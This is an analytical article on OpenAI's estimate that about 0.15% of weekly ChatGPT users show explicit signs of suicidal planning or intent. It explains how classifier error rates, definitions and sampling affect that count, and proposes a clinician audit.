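# OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide

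## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes and runs the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a week had "conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent".

OpenAI published only percentages. The figure most readers saw, "more than a million people a week", comes from taking 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which is 1.2 million. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had announced the user count earlier that month, as ABC7 Bay Area noted in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

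News reports repeated the estimate of more than a million people a week in May 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gave no figure and only called such situations rare.

### Who falls within the 0.15%

A weekly active user is anyone who uses ChatGPT at least once in a given week, whether they ask for one recipe or talk to it all day. Prevalence is the share of a group that has a given condition or behaviour in a stated period. OpenAI's estimate is a weekly prevalence of 3 in every 2,000 users. The same person can be counted in more than one week, so adding up 52 weekly figures would not give the number of people in a year.

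Three words describe what OpenAI was looking for, and OpenAI used them in the post without defining them.

- Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, anywhere from a passing thought to active consideration. A person who writes "I've been having thoughts of suicide again", and no more than that, expresses ideation.
- Planning means working out how or when. A person who writes that they have settled on a day is planning.
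- Intent means meaning to do it. A person who writes that they have made up their mind expresses intent, even if they mention no plan.

The 0.15% covers planning and intent, the narrower and more serious part of this range. It includes only explicit indicators, so a user who hints should fall outside it. OpenAI also qualified the estimate with the word "potential". The signs come from what people typed, and nobody had diagnosed those people. The estimate does not measure how many went on to attempt suicide.

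OpenAI gave a second figure in the same sentence, and it is easy to misread. The company wrote that about 0.05% of messages contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent". This category is wider because it includes hints and ideation. The percentage is still smaller because even a very distressed person's messages in a week may mostly be about other things, and the total includes all of them.

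Suppose 10,000 people send 100 messages each in a week, a million messages in all. Then 0.15% of the people is 15, and 0.05% of the messages is 500. Some of those 500 messages come from people outside the 15 who expressed passing thoughts of suicide or only hinted at them, so dividing 500 by 15 does not show how many messages about suicide each of the 15 sent. OpenAI also did not say whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's own replies.

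The post does not give the share of users who express suicidal ideation. News reports have often described OpenAI's estimate in looser terms, as if it covered them all. Engadget, in *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, wrote that more than a million of ChatGPT's weekly users "express suicidal thoughts". That is reasonable as a minimum, since people who are planning suicide are also thinking about it. But it is probably too low as an estimate of how many users have such thoughts, perhaps by a lot, because it leaves out everyone who expressed the thought without a plan or an intention. The phrase "talk about suicide", used in many headlines, is looser still. It would include a student writing an essay on suicide prevention and a mother worried about her son, neither of whom OpenAI was trying to count.

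### The two other groups

OpenAI published three pairs of figures, one of which covers suicide. The second pair covers psychosis (losing touch with reality, such as by hearing voices or holding firm delusions) and mania (abnormally high mood and energy, often with very little sleep). OpenAI said it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies and tend to be intense. It added that its existing work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute form of depression. The third pair covers emotional reliance, meaning signs that a user has become attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships with people, their well-being or their obligations.

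| What the conversations or messages indicate | Share of a week's users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI noted in a footnote that some users and messages show more than one type of risk. For example, a person can be both suicidal and heavily attached to the chatbot. The three user percentages add up to 0.37%, which would be the share of users in at least one group if nobody belonged to more than one. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 0.15%. The actual share is between these figures, but OpenAI did not publish it.

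OpenAI's post gave three similar percentages, which made some mix-ups likely. Health Tech World, in *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), reported that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of emergencies "including mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts". That figure covers only psychosis and mania. A reader who took it as the suicide figure would get 560,000 people a week, less than half the number OpenAI's estimate implies.

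OpenAI called conversations of this kind "extremely rare". Platformer, a technology newsletter, wrote in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the numbers may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Both descriptions are accurate, because three in 2,000 is a small share, but with 800 million users it amounts to more than a million people. Someone designing a detection system has to account for the rarity, for reasons explained below, while a health service planning for demand would want the headcount.

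### Why the figures appeared when they did

The post of 27 October 2025 was mainly a progress report on a new version of ChatGPT, describing how OpenAI had made it and how well it was working. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the company began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, then the default model behind ChatGPT, to make it better at recognizing and supporting people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the post, compared the new version's test results with those of the 15 August version. The post opened with OpenAI's claim that the model now gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. The prevalence figures came further down, in bullet points among the test scores.

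The 65% to 80% figure describes ChatGPT's answers, while the 0.15% figure describes what users write. Improving those answers could leave the 0.15% unchanged, so the post does not claim that fewer users had become suicidal.

OpenAI prepared the update during a difficult few months. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT at length. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists wrongful death among its seven claims. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI denied responsibility, and the case was still pending in December 2025.

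OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines filed suit. The company wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. It said it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would calm such conversations by grounding the person in reality. It also raised the possibility of letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone on their behalf in severe cases. OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Trusted Contact, nine months later.

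In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also put pressure on OpenAI, writing of their "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers (WHYY, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). They had unusual leverage because they oversee nonprofits such as OpenAI and were then reviewing its plan to restructure its business. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, according to The Tribune. A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other technology firms the week before.

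Later in the month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain, among other things, how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". Its main concern was children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it was demanding information, not accusing the companies of wrongdoing. OpenAI's October post would only partly answer the orders, because the company did not break its percentages down by age.

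Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* presented the figures alongside the lawsuit and the FTC inquiry, as did other outlets, but OpenAI mentioned neither in its October post. The update is enough to explain the post's date, since OpenAI had already planned to report after an update. It does less to explain why the company published prevalence figures, which a report on better answers did not strictly need. The lawsuit and the inquiries may well have influenced that decision, though this is an inference from the timing.

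### Measuring something rare

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, far too many for staff to read all their conversations. Finding the ones about suicide requires a classifier, an automated system that sorts messages or conversations into categories, as an email spam filter does. OpenAI already used classifiers to block some of ChatGPT's replies, and in its August post it admitted that harmful content had sometimes got through because the classifier underestimated its severity.

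Three measures describe how well a classifier performs, and one invented example can illustrate them all. In a set of 1,000 conversations, 10 show suicidal intent. The classifier flags 12 conversations, 8 of which are among those 10.

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
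- Specificity is the share of cases *without* the condition that the classifier correctly leaves alone. Of the 990 other conversations it wrongly flagged 4 and left 986, so specificity is 99.6%.

Notice that the classifier's raw count came out too high, at 12 instead of 10, even though it missed two people.

A classifier that flags the faintest hint will miss few real cases (high recall) but raise many false alarms (low precision), and a stricter one will do the reverse. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that to get useful recall "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Few news reports mentioned this caveat to the prevalence figures. OpenAI did not disclose its own precision or recall, and it did not mention specificity, which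 determines how many healthy people such a test flags by mistake.

The company was otherwise fairly open that its numbers were provisional. It said they came from an "initial analysis" and called them its "current best estimates" for production traffic, meaning real ChatGPT conversations rather than tests. It warned that because the events are so uncommon, small differences in method can significantly change the result. If a slightly stricter definition excluded 5 of every 10,000 users from the group, the estimate would fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, and at 800 million users the number of people would drop from 1.2 million to 800,000.

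OpenAI also wrote that the estimates "may change materially" because its users' behaviour may change, its measurement methods may mature, and it may revise its taxonomies. The taxonomies are written guides that define what counts as a sensitive conversation and what a good or bad answer to one looks like. Of the three reasons, only a change in users' behaviour has anything to do with how many people are suicidal. If OpenAI published a figure of 0.25% next year, an outsider could not tell whether more users were in danger or the company had become better at noticing them. OpenAI cautioned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

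So far there is little newer data to compare. In October 2025, Platformer hoped for an update within six months or a year. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that May, described such cases as uncommon but gave no percentage. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The increase of 150,000 came entirely from the larger user count.

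## How a conversation comes to be counted

Suppose a woman opens ChatGPT on a Tuesday to ask about getting out of a lease. Over the next hour she writes that she is exhausted, then that nobody would notice if she were gone, and finally that she has chosen the day she will end her life. On Wednesday she uses ChatGPT again to ask for a pasta recipe.

She is one weekly active user. Her last message on Tuesday is an explicit sign of planning, which puts her in the 0.15%, and she counts once even if she wrote it 20 times. She might add two messages to the message figure, because her remark that nobody would notice could qualify along with the message about the day. The recipe request counts only toward the total number of messages.

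### How software finds the message

OpenAI has not explained how it got from conversations like hers to the October estimate, but two days after publishing the estimate, it described its general method for detecting self-harm content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers first pick out content on that subject, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it using a written policy. Safety Reasoner needs too much computing power to run on everything people type. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts.

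In the woman's case, the fast classifier probably wouldn't flag the messages about the lease and the recipe. It should flag the message about the day, and perhaps the remark before it, and Safety Reasoner would then classify each one. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover cases that the first stage missed, which is a good reason to set the first stage for high recall, as OpenAI does.

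OpenAI uses this system to decide how ChatGPT should respond. The 0.15% figure may have come from the same system or from a separate analysis of past chats.

### The taxonomy and the five steps

In its October post, OpenAI set out a five-step process, in the course of which it builds and refines its taxonomies:

1. Define the problem, by mapping out the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, data from real conversations and user research.
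3. Validate the approach, by having outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Mitigate the risks, by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Measure again, and make more changes where needed.

The definition used at the fifth step may therefore differ from the one used at the second. OpenAI can change the definition by giving Safety Reasoner a new policy. This takes less time than retraining a traditional classifier, which learns its boundary from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained whenever the definition changes.

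The 0.15% figure depends only on how the taxonomy defines a sensitive conversation, while OpenAI's claim that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65% also depends on how it defines a good answer.

The more than 170 clinicians who took part seem to have worked mostly on ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says they wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the model's responses, and gave general guidance. It does not list reading users' messages and marking which ones showed suicidal intent. OpenAI's post also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the count, because clinicians can agree that a user is suicidal and still disagree about how ChatGPT should reply.

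### Hard cases

Once the woman with the lease names a day, her conversation is easy to classify. Many others are harder, and the table shows how OpenAI's published wording applies to eight of them.

| What the user writes | Does the person count towards the 0.15%? | Does the message count towards the 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|
| "I wish I could disappear" | No | Depends on the context |
| A novelist's scene in which a character plans suicide | No, if the intent must be the user's own | No, on the same condition |
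| A parent's fear that a son is suicidal | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |
| A nurse's question about warning signs in patients | No | No |
| An account of a past attempt | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI does not say |
| Role-play as a character who means to die | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI does not say |
| Self-injury with no wish to die | No | No |
| Slang for suicide in another language | Yes, if it plainly states a plan or intent | Yes, if it refers to the user's own thoughts or intent |

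People often say "I wish I could disappear" after an embarrassing meeting, but after an hour of messages about hopelessness, the same sentence may be a veiled wish to die. It isn't an explicit plan in either case, so it should affect only the message figure.

Whether the novelist's and the parent's conversations are counted depends on whose intent matters. OpenAI does not specify this in the sentence containing the 0.15% estimate, although elsewhere in the post it says it aims to detect when "a user may be experiencing thoughts of suicide". The company is clearer about a related product, a free tool that outside developers use to screen content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines a self-harm category that includes content depicting such acts, and a narrower intent category in which "the speaker expresses" that they are engaging in self-harm or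 intend to. A novelist's scene could fall into the first category but not the second.

The nurse's question contains no sign of intent, but a person at risk might ask the same question, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the wording alone. Role-play has a similar problem, since some people give a character feelings they do not share and others use a character to express their own. The word "potential" in OpenAI's estimate could be read broadly enough to include either kind of conversation.

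Self-injury without a wish to die is not "suicidal planning or intent", but the developer tool's categories group suicide with other self-injury and with eating disorders. If the October estimate used a classifier with similar categories, and no later step separated the cases, the 0.15% would include some people who were hurting themselves but were not suicidal.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the distinctions a taxonomy has to make. The paper studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by the company Slingshot AI, and printed the full instructions for a language model that judged transcripts. Under these instructions, past suicidal thoughts do not count if they are clearly over, but the model should be cautious when "past" means the last few days or weeks. Self-injury counts when it is becoming more frequent or severe, or the person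 fears losing control, but not when the person is resisting the urge and has ways of coping. A clear denial of intent weighs heavily against flagging a conversation, unless there is evidence of planning.

Even these instructions, which run to several pages, leave a lot to judgment. They use almost the same sentence, "I don't want to be here anymore", as an example of ordinary distress when "here" means the person's situation and of a veiled death wish when it means being alive.

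Software may also fail to recognize slang. Stamatis and colleagues reported an extreme case in which a user of Ash had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later used the code alone, Ash's safety classifier missed it, although the chatbot itself recognized what the symbols meant and offered crisis resources. A classifier could miss a regional euphemism in much the same way.

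### What OpenAI has not published

An outsider trying to reproduce the 0.15% would lack nearly everything needed.

- **The taxonomy's text.** Without it, nobody outside the company can settle the unclear cases above.
- **The sampling method and the confidence interval.** OpenAI has not disclosed how many users it examined or how it chose them. If it looked at a random 10,000 and found 15, chance alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.25%. With a million users and 1,500 cases, the range would be only 0.14% to 0.16%.
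- **The threshold.** Classifiers typically produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a case counts. The Raine lawsuit shows how much can depend on this choice. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The strictest of these counts is a sixteenth of the loosest.
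- **The languages covered.** OpenAI's documentation for the developer tool mentions better accuracy across forty languages, without scores for each. The October post does not mention languages.
- **The error rates.** Precision and recall are missing, as noted earlier.

OpenAI publishes accuracy scores for related systems. It reports that its developer tool scored 0.841 out of 1 for self-harm and 0.826 for self-harm intent in a test on public data. These scores summarize how well precision holds up as the threshold is loosened to catch more real cases. They depend on how common real cases are in the test set, so they don't carry over directly to ChatGPT, where such cases are rare. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives Safety Reasoner scores of 82.8% and 81.3%, using a measure that combines precision and recall, on two general sets of moderation examples that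 are not specific to suicide.

The system card addendum that accompanied the October post also doesn't explain how OpenAI counts these conversations. It contains scores for a category called "self-harm/intent", but they measure whether ChatGPT's answers broke OpenAI's policies.

### How well machines and clinicians detect risk

The Ash study comes closest to a public test of this kind of counting. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share data for research. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot AI. The judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, a broader target than OpenAI's.

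To check the judge, clinicians read a random sample of 600 of these conversations without seeing how the software had labelled them. For this check, a conversation counted as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least three of four runs.

| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the conversation | 6 | 5 |
| Judge did not flag it | 0 | 589 |

The judge caught all six real cases, and its specificity was 99.2%. But 5 of its 11 flags were wrong, so its precision was only 55%. Counting flags would have put the share of conversations showing risk at 1.8%, when the clinicians found 1.0%. The recall of 100% is also uncertain because it is based on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

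In the September batch, the judge flagged 576 of the 10,000 conversations at least once in four runs, but 318 of those got only one or two flags. Requiring three flags would have cut the count to 258, less than half. The company raised the threshold to three for December because the looser rule was producing more false alarms than its clinicians could keep up with.

Ash also has a live safety classifier, which resembles the arrangement OpenAI described: a fast first stage built for recall, then a language model to weed out false alarms. Across both batches it detected 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found real risk in 80. So even if all 456 detections were correct, the live classifier missed 80 of 536 real cases, or 15%. (The chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.)

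These error rates cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT. People come to Ash to talk about their mental health, so risk, and presumably language that could be mistaken for it, is more common there. But the study shows that even a carefully designed system with very high specificity can produce a count nearly twice the true one.

A second study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), is less relevant to counting than its title suggests. It checked the automated scoring of VERA-MH against clinicians' ratings. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. Language models played ten invented users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Six clinicians, all employed by Spring Health, rated the conversations, with three assigned to each.

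In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded chatbots' behaviour, as OpenAI's experts did. Before any correction for chance, they disagreed with one another about 25% of the time, much like OpenAI's experts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the main automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The four automated judges tested identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. One part of the scoring covers whether the chatbot noticed the risk, but the paper warns against using it alone to measure detection accuracy.

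The clinicians also rated how much danger each invented user was in and how openly the user disclosed it, and Bentley and colleagues compared these ratings with the script. Of the 208 risk ratings, 71.6% matched. In 53 of the 59 that did not, the clinicians saw less risk than the script called for. Of the 178 disclosure ratings, which could be low, moderate or high, only 36.5% matched, compared with about 33% expected from picking one of the three at random.

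This number is discouraging because disclosure is close to the distinction OpenAI relies on when it separates explicit signs from implicit ones. The fault may lie with the simulated users rather than the clinicians, since a language model told to be guarded may have disclosed everything anyway. The data are not enough to tell, because a simulated user has no real state of mind to check. Counting real users involves a related problem, because Ash's judge was measured against clinicians reading transcripts, and they could be wrong about the person too.

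### Signs spread over several chats

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds of the classifiers it used to block harmful content, which had underestimated the severity of some content. If the October estimate relied on classifiers with the same tendency, it would have been too low, and adjusting them would have raised it.

The same post mentioned research into keeping ChatGPT's behaviour reliable when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The result appeared in May 2026. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs that build up within a conversation, and had introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes written by a model trained for safety reasoning that carry relevant context from one conversation to the next. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious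 safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they contain some mistakes.

In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. These tests again measured answers, and OpenAI has not said whether it uses the summaries to estimate prevalence. They are also separate from the decision to send a Trusted Contact alert, which OpenAI makes only after human review.

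They could still change a future count. Suppose the woman with the lease had never named a day. On Tuesday she writes only that nobody would notice if she were gone, and on Thursday, in a new chat, she asks how to make sure her sister gets her savings and her cat. Each conversation looks harmless enough alone, and neither contains an explicit sign of planning. She would not be in the 0.15% under the October wording, although a friend who read both chats would be worried.

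## What false alarms and missed cases do to the estimate

Software can miss a woman who names a date for her suicide, and it can flag a novelist whose scene reads like a confession. In a footnote on precision and recall, OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

If 100 people in a million have a disease, a test with perfect recall and 99.9% specificity finds all 100, but it also flags one in every 1,000 healthy people, or about 1,000 more. The number of positive tests is then about 11 times the number of patients.

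OpenAI's estimate is 15 users in 10,000, so false alarms should distort it less than they would distort a count of that disease. How much less depends on the system's error rates.

### From the flagged share to the true share

Let r be the share of users that a system flags, p the share who really meet the definition, s the recall and c the specificity. Then

r = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

The first part, p·s, is the real cases that the system catches. The rest is false alarms: the share of users who are not cases, multiplied by the share of those users that the system flags anyway. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms with p gives r + c − 1 = p(s + c − 1), and therefore

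p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and how to adjust it. The adjustment is called the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The table applies the correction to 800 million users, of whom the system flags 0.15%, or 1.2 million. The recall and specificity values are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

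| Specificity | Share of flags that are real | True number at 50% recall | True number at 80% recall | True number at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.4 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 99.95% | 67% | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 0.8 million |
| 99.9% | 33% | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | 0.4 million |

In the column for 80% recall, the system misses a fifth of the real cases. If it raises no false alarms, the estimate of 1.2 million is too low, and the true number is 1.5 million. If its specificity is 99.9%, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million flags are false. The other 400,000 are real, and adding the 100,000 people the system missed brings the total to 500,000.

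Correcting for a specificity that sounds nearly perfect can cut the estimate by two-thirds, while a drop in recall from 95% to 80% raises it by only about a fifth. This is because the system could wrongly flag almost any ChatGPT user, but it could miss only the very few who do talk about suicide. The two errors can also cancel out. At 80% recall and 99.97% specificity, the system would miss about 240,000 people and wrongly flag about as many, so the count of 1.2 million would be correct only by chance.

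Companies that measure rare content have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, described a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest runs every day. They calculated that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of all flags false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For OpenAI's estimate, that threshold would be 15 wrongly flagged users per 100,000.

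OpenAI has not said whether 0.15% is the raw share of users its system flagged or a figure already corrected for errors. If it is already corrected, the table does not apply, because correcting it again would subtract the false alarms twice.

If the figure is raw, specificity can't have been much below 99.85%, since false alarms alone would then have exceeded 0.15% of users. The correction formula would also return a negative number of people, which *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists as a common problem. The judge in the Ash study wrongly flagged 5 of 594 conversations, or 0.84%, more than five times OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. OpenAI's method must have raised far fewer false alarms per user than that judge did per conversation. This is plausible, because most people ask ChatGPT about things like leases or recipes.

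A false alarm may also involve someone who is struggling. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's experts examine false alarms, they typically find material close to the policy line. On ChatGPT, the equivalent would be someone who has thoughts of suicide but no plan or intention. Counting that person is an error under OpenAI's definition, though a friend or doctor would still want to know about those thoughts.

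False alarms can also make a change look smaller than it is. Suppose recall is 80%, specificity is 99.9%, and the true number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week doubles from 500,000 to a million. The false alarms stay at about 800,000, so the flagged share rises by only a third, from 0.15% to 0.20%.

### How errors add up over a week

The specificity in the table is per user per week. Software that judges messages one at a time must be far more accurate on each message to reach the same specificity.

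Suppose the software wrongly flags one message in 100,000. ChatGPT's users sent roughly 25 messages each per week in July 2025, based on totals in *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). With 25 chances a week to make a mistake about each person, the software would wrongly flag about 0.025% of users, or 200,000 out of 800 million. At one message in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 2 million people, more than OpenAI's entire estimate.

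This assumes that mistakes fall at random, but they probably cluster among certain users. A novelist might set off 30 false alarms in an afternoon and still be only one wrongly counted person, so the same error rate would wrongly count fewer than 200,000 people. The software is also about 40 times as likely to miscount someone who sends 1,000 messages a week as someone who sends 25.

The software is more likely to detect a person who writes several explicit messages than a person who writes one. If it catches 80% of explicit messages and its misses are random, it will miss a person who writes three of them less than 1% of the time. But someone who uses slang or a private code will probably use it in all three messages, and the software may then miss them all.

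### How many messages each person sent

OpenAI's two suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, limit how much the people it counted could have written about suicide in a week.

OpenAI's estimate counts 15 of every 10,000 users. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, 10,000 users send 250,000, of which 0.05%, or 125, contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Dividing by the 15 people gives about eight messages each, a third of the average user's weekly total. That ratio is the same whatever the average is. Across all of ChatGPT, an average of 25 gives roughly 10 million such messages a week, and the count comes to 1.2 million people.

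Eight messages per person is an upper bound, because some of the 10 million messages come from people outside the 1.2 million. If they wrote half of the messages, the average for each counted person would be about four. The average is presumably at least one, since a person has to write something explicit to be counted. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages could put the upper bound anywhere between about seven and nine and a half, and it would be higher if OpenAI's message figure includes ChatGPT's replies.

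An average doesn't show whether the messages came from one long crisis or many brief mentions. All 1.2 million people might have written about eight such messages each, or 95% of them might have written three each and the other 5%, some 60,000 people, about 110 each. The average is the same, but in the second case a small group is spending much of its week talking to ChatGPT about suicide.

The Raine lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged two or three of Adam Raine's messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. He would have counted at most once in the user figure in any of those weeks, but his contribution to the message figure would have grown roughly tenfold.

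Other evidence makes an uneven distribution likely. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study OpenAI co-authored, ran classifiers for signs of emotional use, such as pet names, over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. For most of these users, most of the classifiers rarely or never flagged a conversation. For the top tenth, they flagged conversations regularly, and for a few people they flagged more than half of their conversations. The study did not measure suicidal intent, but messages about suicide are probably spread unevenly too.

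### People the count leaves out

The correction can add back people whose explicit messages the software missed, but the estimate still leaves out people who never wrote anything explicit, and there may be many of them.

Some people hide their intention altogether, and even those in great danger often deny suicidal thoughts when asked. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2003 study by Busch and colleagues in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their final conversations. That figure does not give the share of cases OpenAI's count misses, because those patients had all died, and most people who think about suicide do not die by it. Patients may also fear that an honest answer will lead to a hospital stay, and that fear is probably weaker with a chatbot.

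Other people only hint at their distress. The same paper notes that much of the distress shared on social media takes the form of metaphor, sarcasm or subtle cues, and a review it cites found that most detection methods work on explicit cases and fail on indirect ones. Missing such hints would make OpenAI's message figure too low but would not affect the user figure, which covers only explicit signs.

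A person may also confide in another company's chatbot, or in a part of ChatGPT that OpenAI did not examine. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled ChatGPT messages but excluded deleted conversations and those of users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI has not said whether the suicide estimate had similar gaps. Omitting deleted chats would be an important gap, because someone who has just written about ending their life has an obvious reason to delete the conversation.

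If false alarms were common, the number of people who wrote something explicit could therefore be well below 1.2 million, even if the number of users who intended to end their lives was well above it.

### An audit that would narrow the range

OpenAI could replace most of the guesswork above with measurement. It would have to publish its definition, draw a random sample of users that includes people its system did not flag, and ask clinicians to read a week of each person's conversations without knowing which users the system had flagged.

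Social media companies already do much of this for public posts. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reviewers label random samples of views to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta gives the result as a 95% range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, or only as an upper limit when violations are too rare to measure precisely. Its *Precision* describes a similar check on content the company has already acted against, to find out how much of it broke the rules.

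The main difficulty is sample size. Clinicians in the Ash study read 600 random conversations and found six real cases. If the true share among ChatGPT users is 0.15%, a random sample of 600 users would contain about one case on average, and 41% of such samples would contain none. Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately would work better. The example below shows what clinicians would typically find that way, assuming 80% recall and 99.95% specificity.

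| Group | Users in the group | Users whose chats clinicians read | Real cases found | Real cases in the whole group (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.2 million | 2,000 | 1,334 | 775,000 to 825,000 |
| Not flagged | 798.8 million | 100,000 | 25 | 130,000 to 295,000 |

Together these give about a million people, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, even though clinicians read chats from 50 times as many people in that group as in the flagged group.

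A smaller sample of unflagged users would be nearly useless. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a check of 4,800 conversations between programmers that a language model had labelled harmless and a second check had not flagged for review. Four were toxic, a miss rate of 0.083%, with a 95% range of 0.023% to 0.213%. That was a good result for the GitHub researchers, but the same result for ChatGPT's unflagged users would mean that OpenAI had missed between 180,000 and 1.7 million people.

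The same problem arises when researchers measure a test's error rates separately and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues applied it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance arose because the study that measured the test's specificity had included only 32 people without HIV.

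The audit in the table would be expensive but possible. If two clinicians read each person's chats for five minutes each, covering 102,000 people would take 17,000 hours. That is 100 hours each for 170 clinicians, about the number who helped OpenAI with its October update.

OpenAI could reduce this by sampling people with high risk scores more often and giving each less weight in the estimate. At Pinterest, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. Dobi and colleagues give every item at least a small chance of selection, however low its score. An audit of ChatGPT would need to do the same, or it would never find a person who writes in a private code, whose messages score close to zero.

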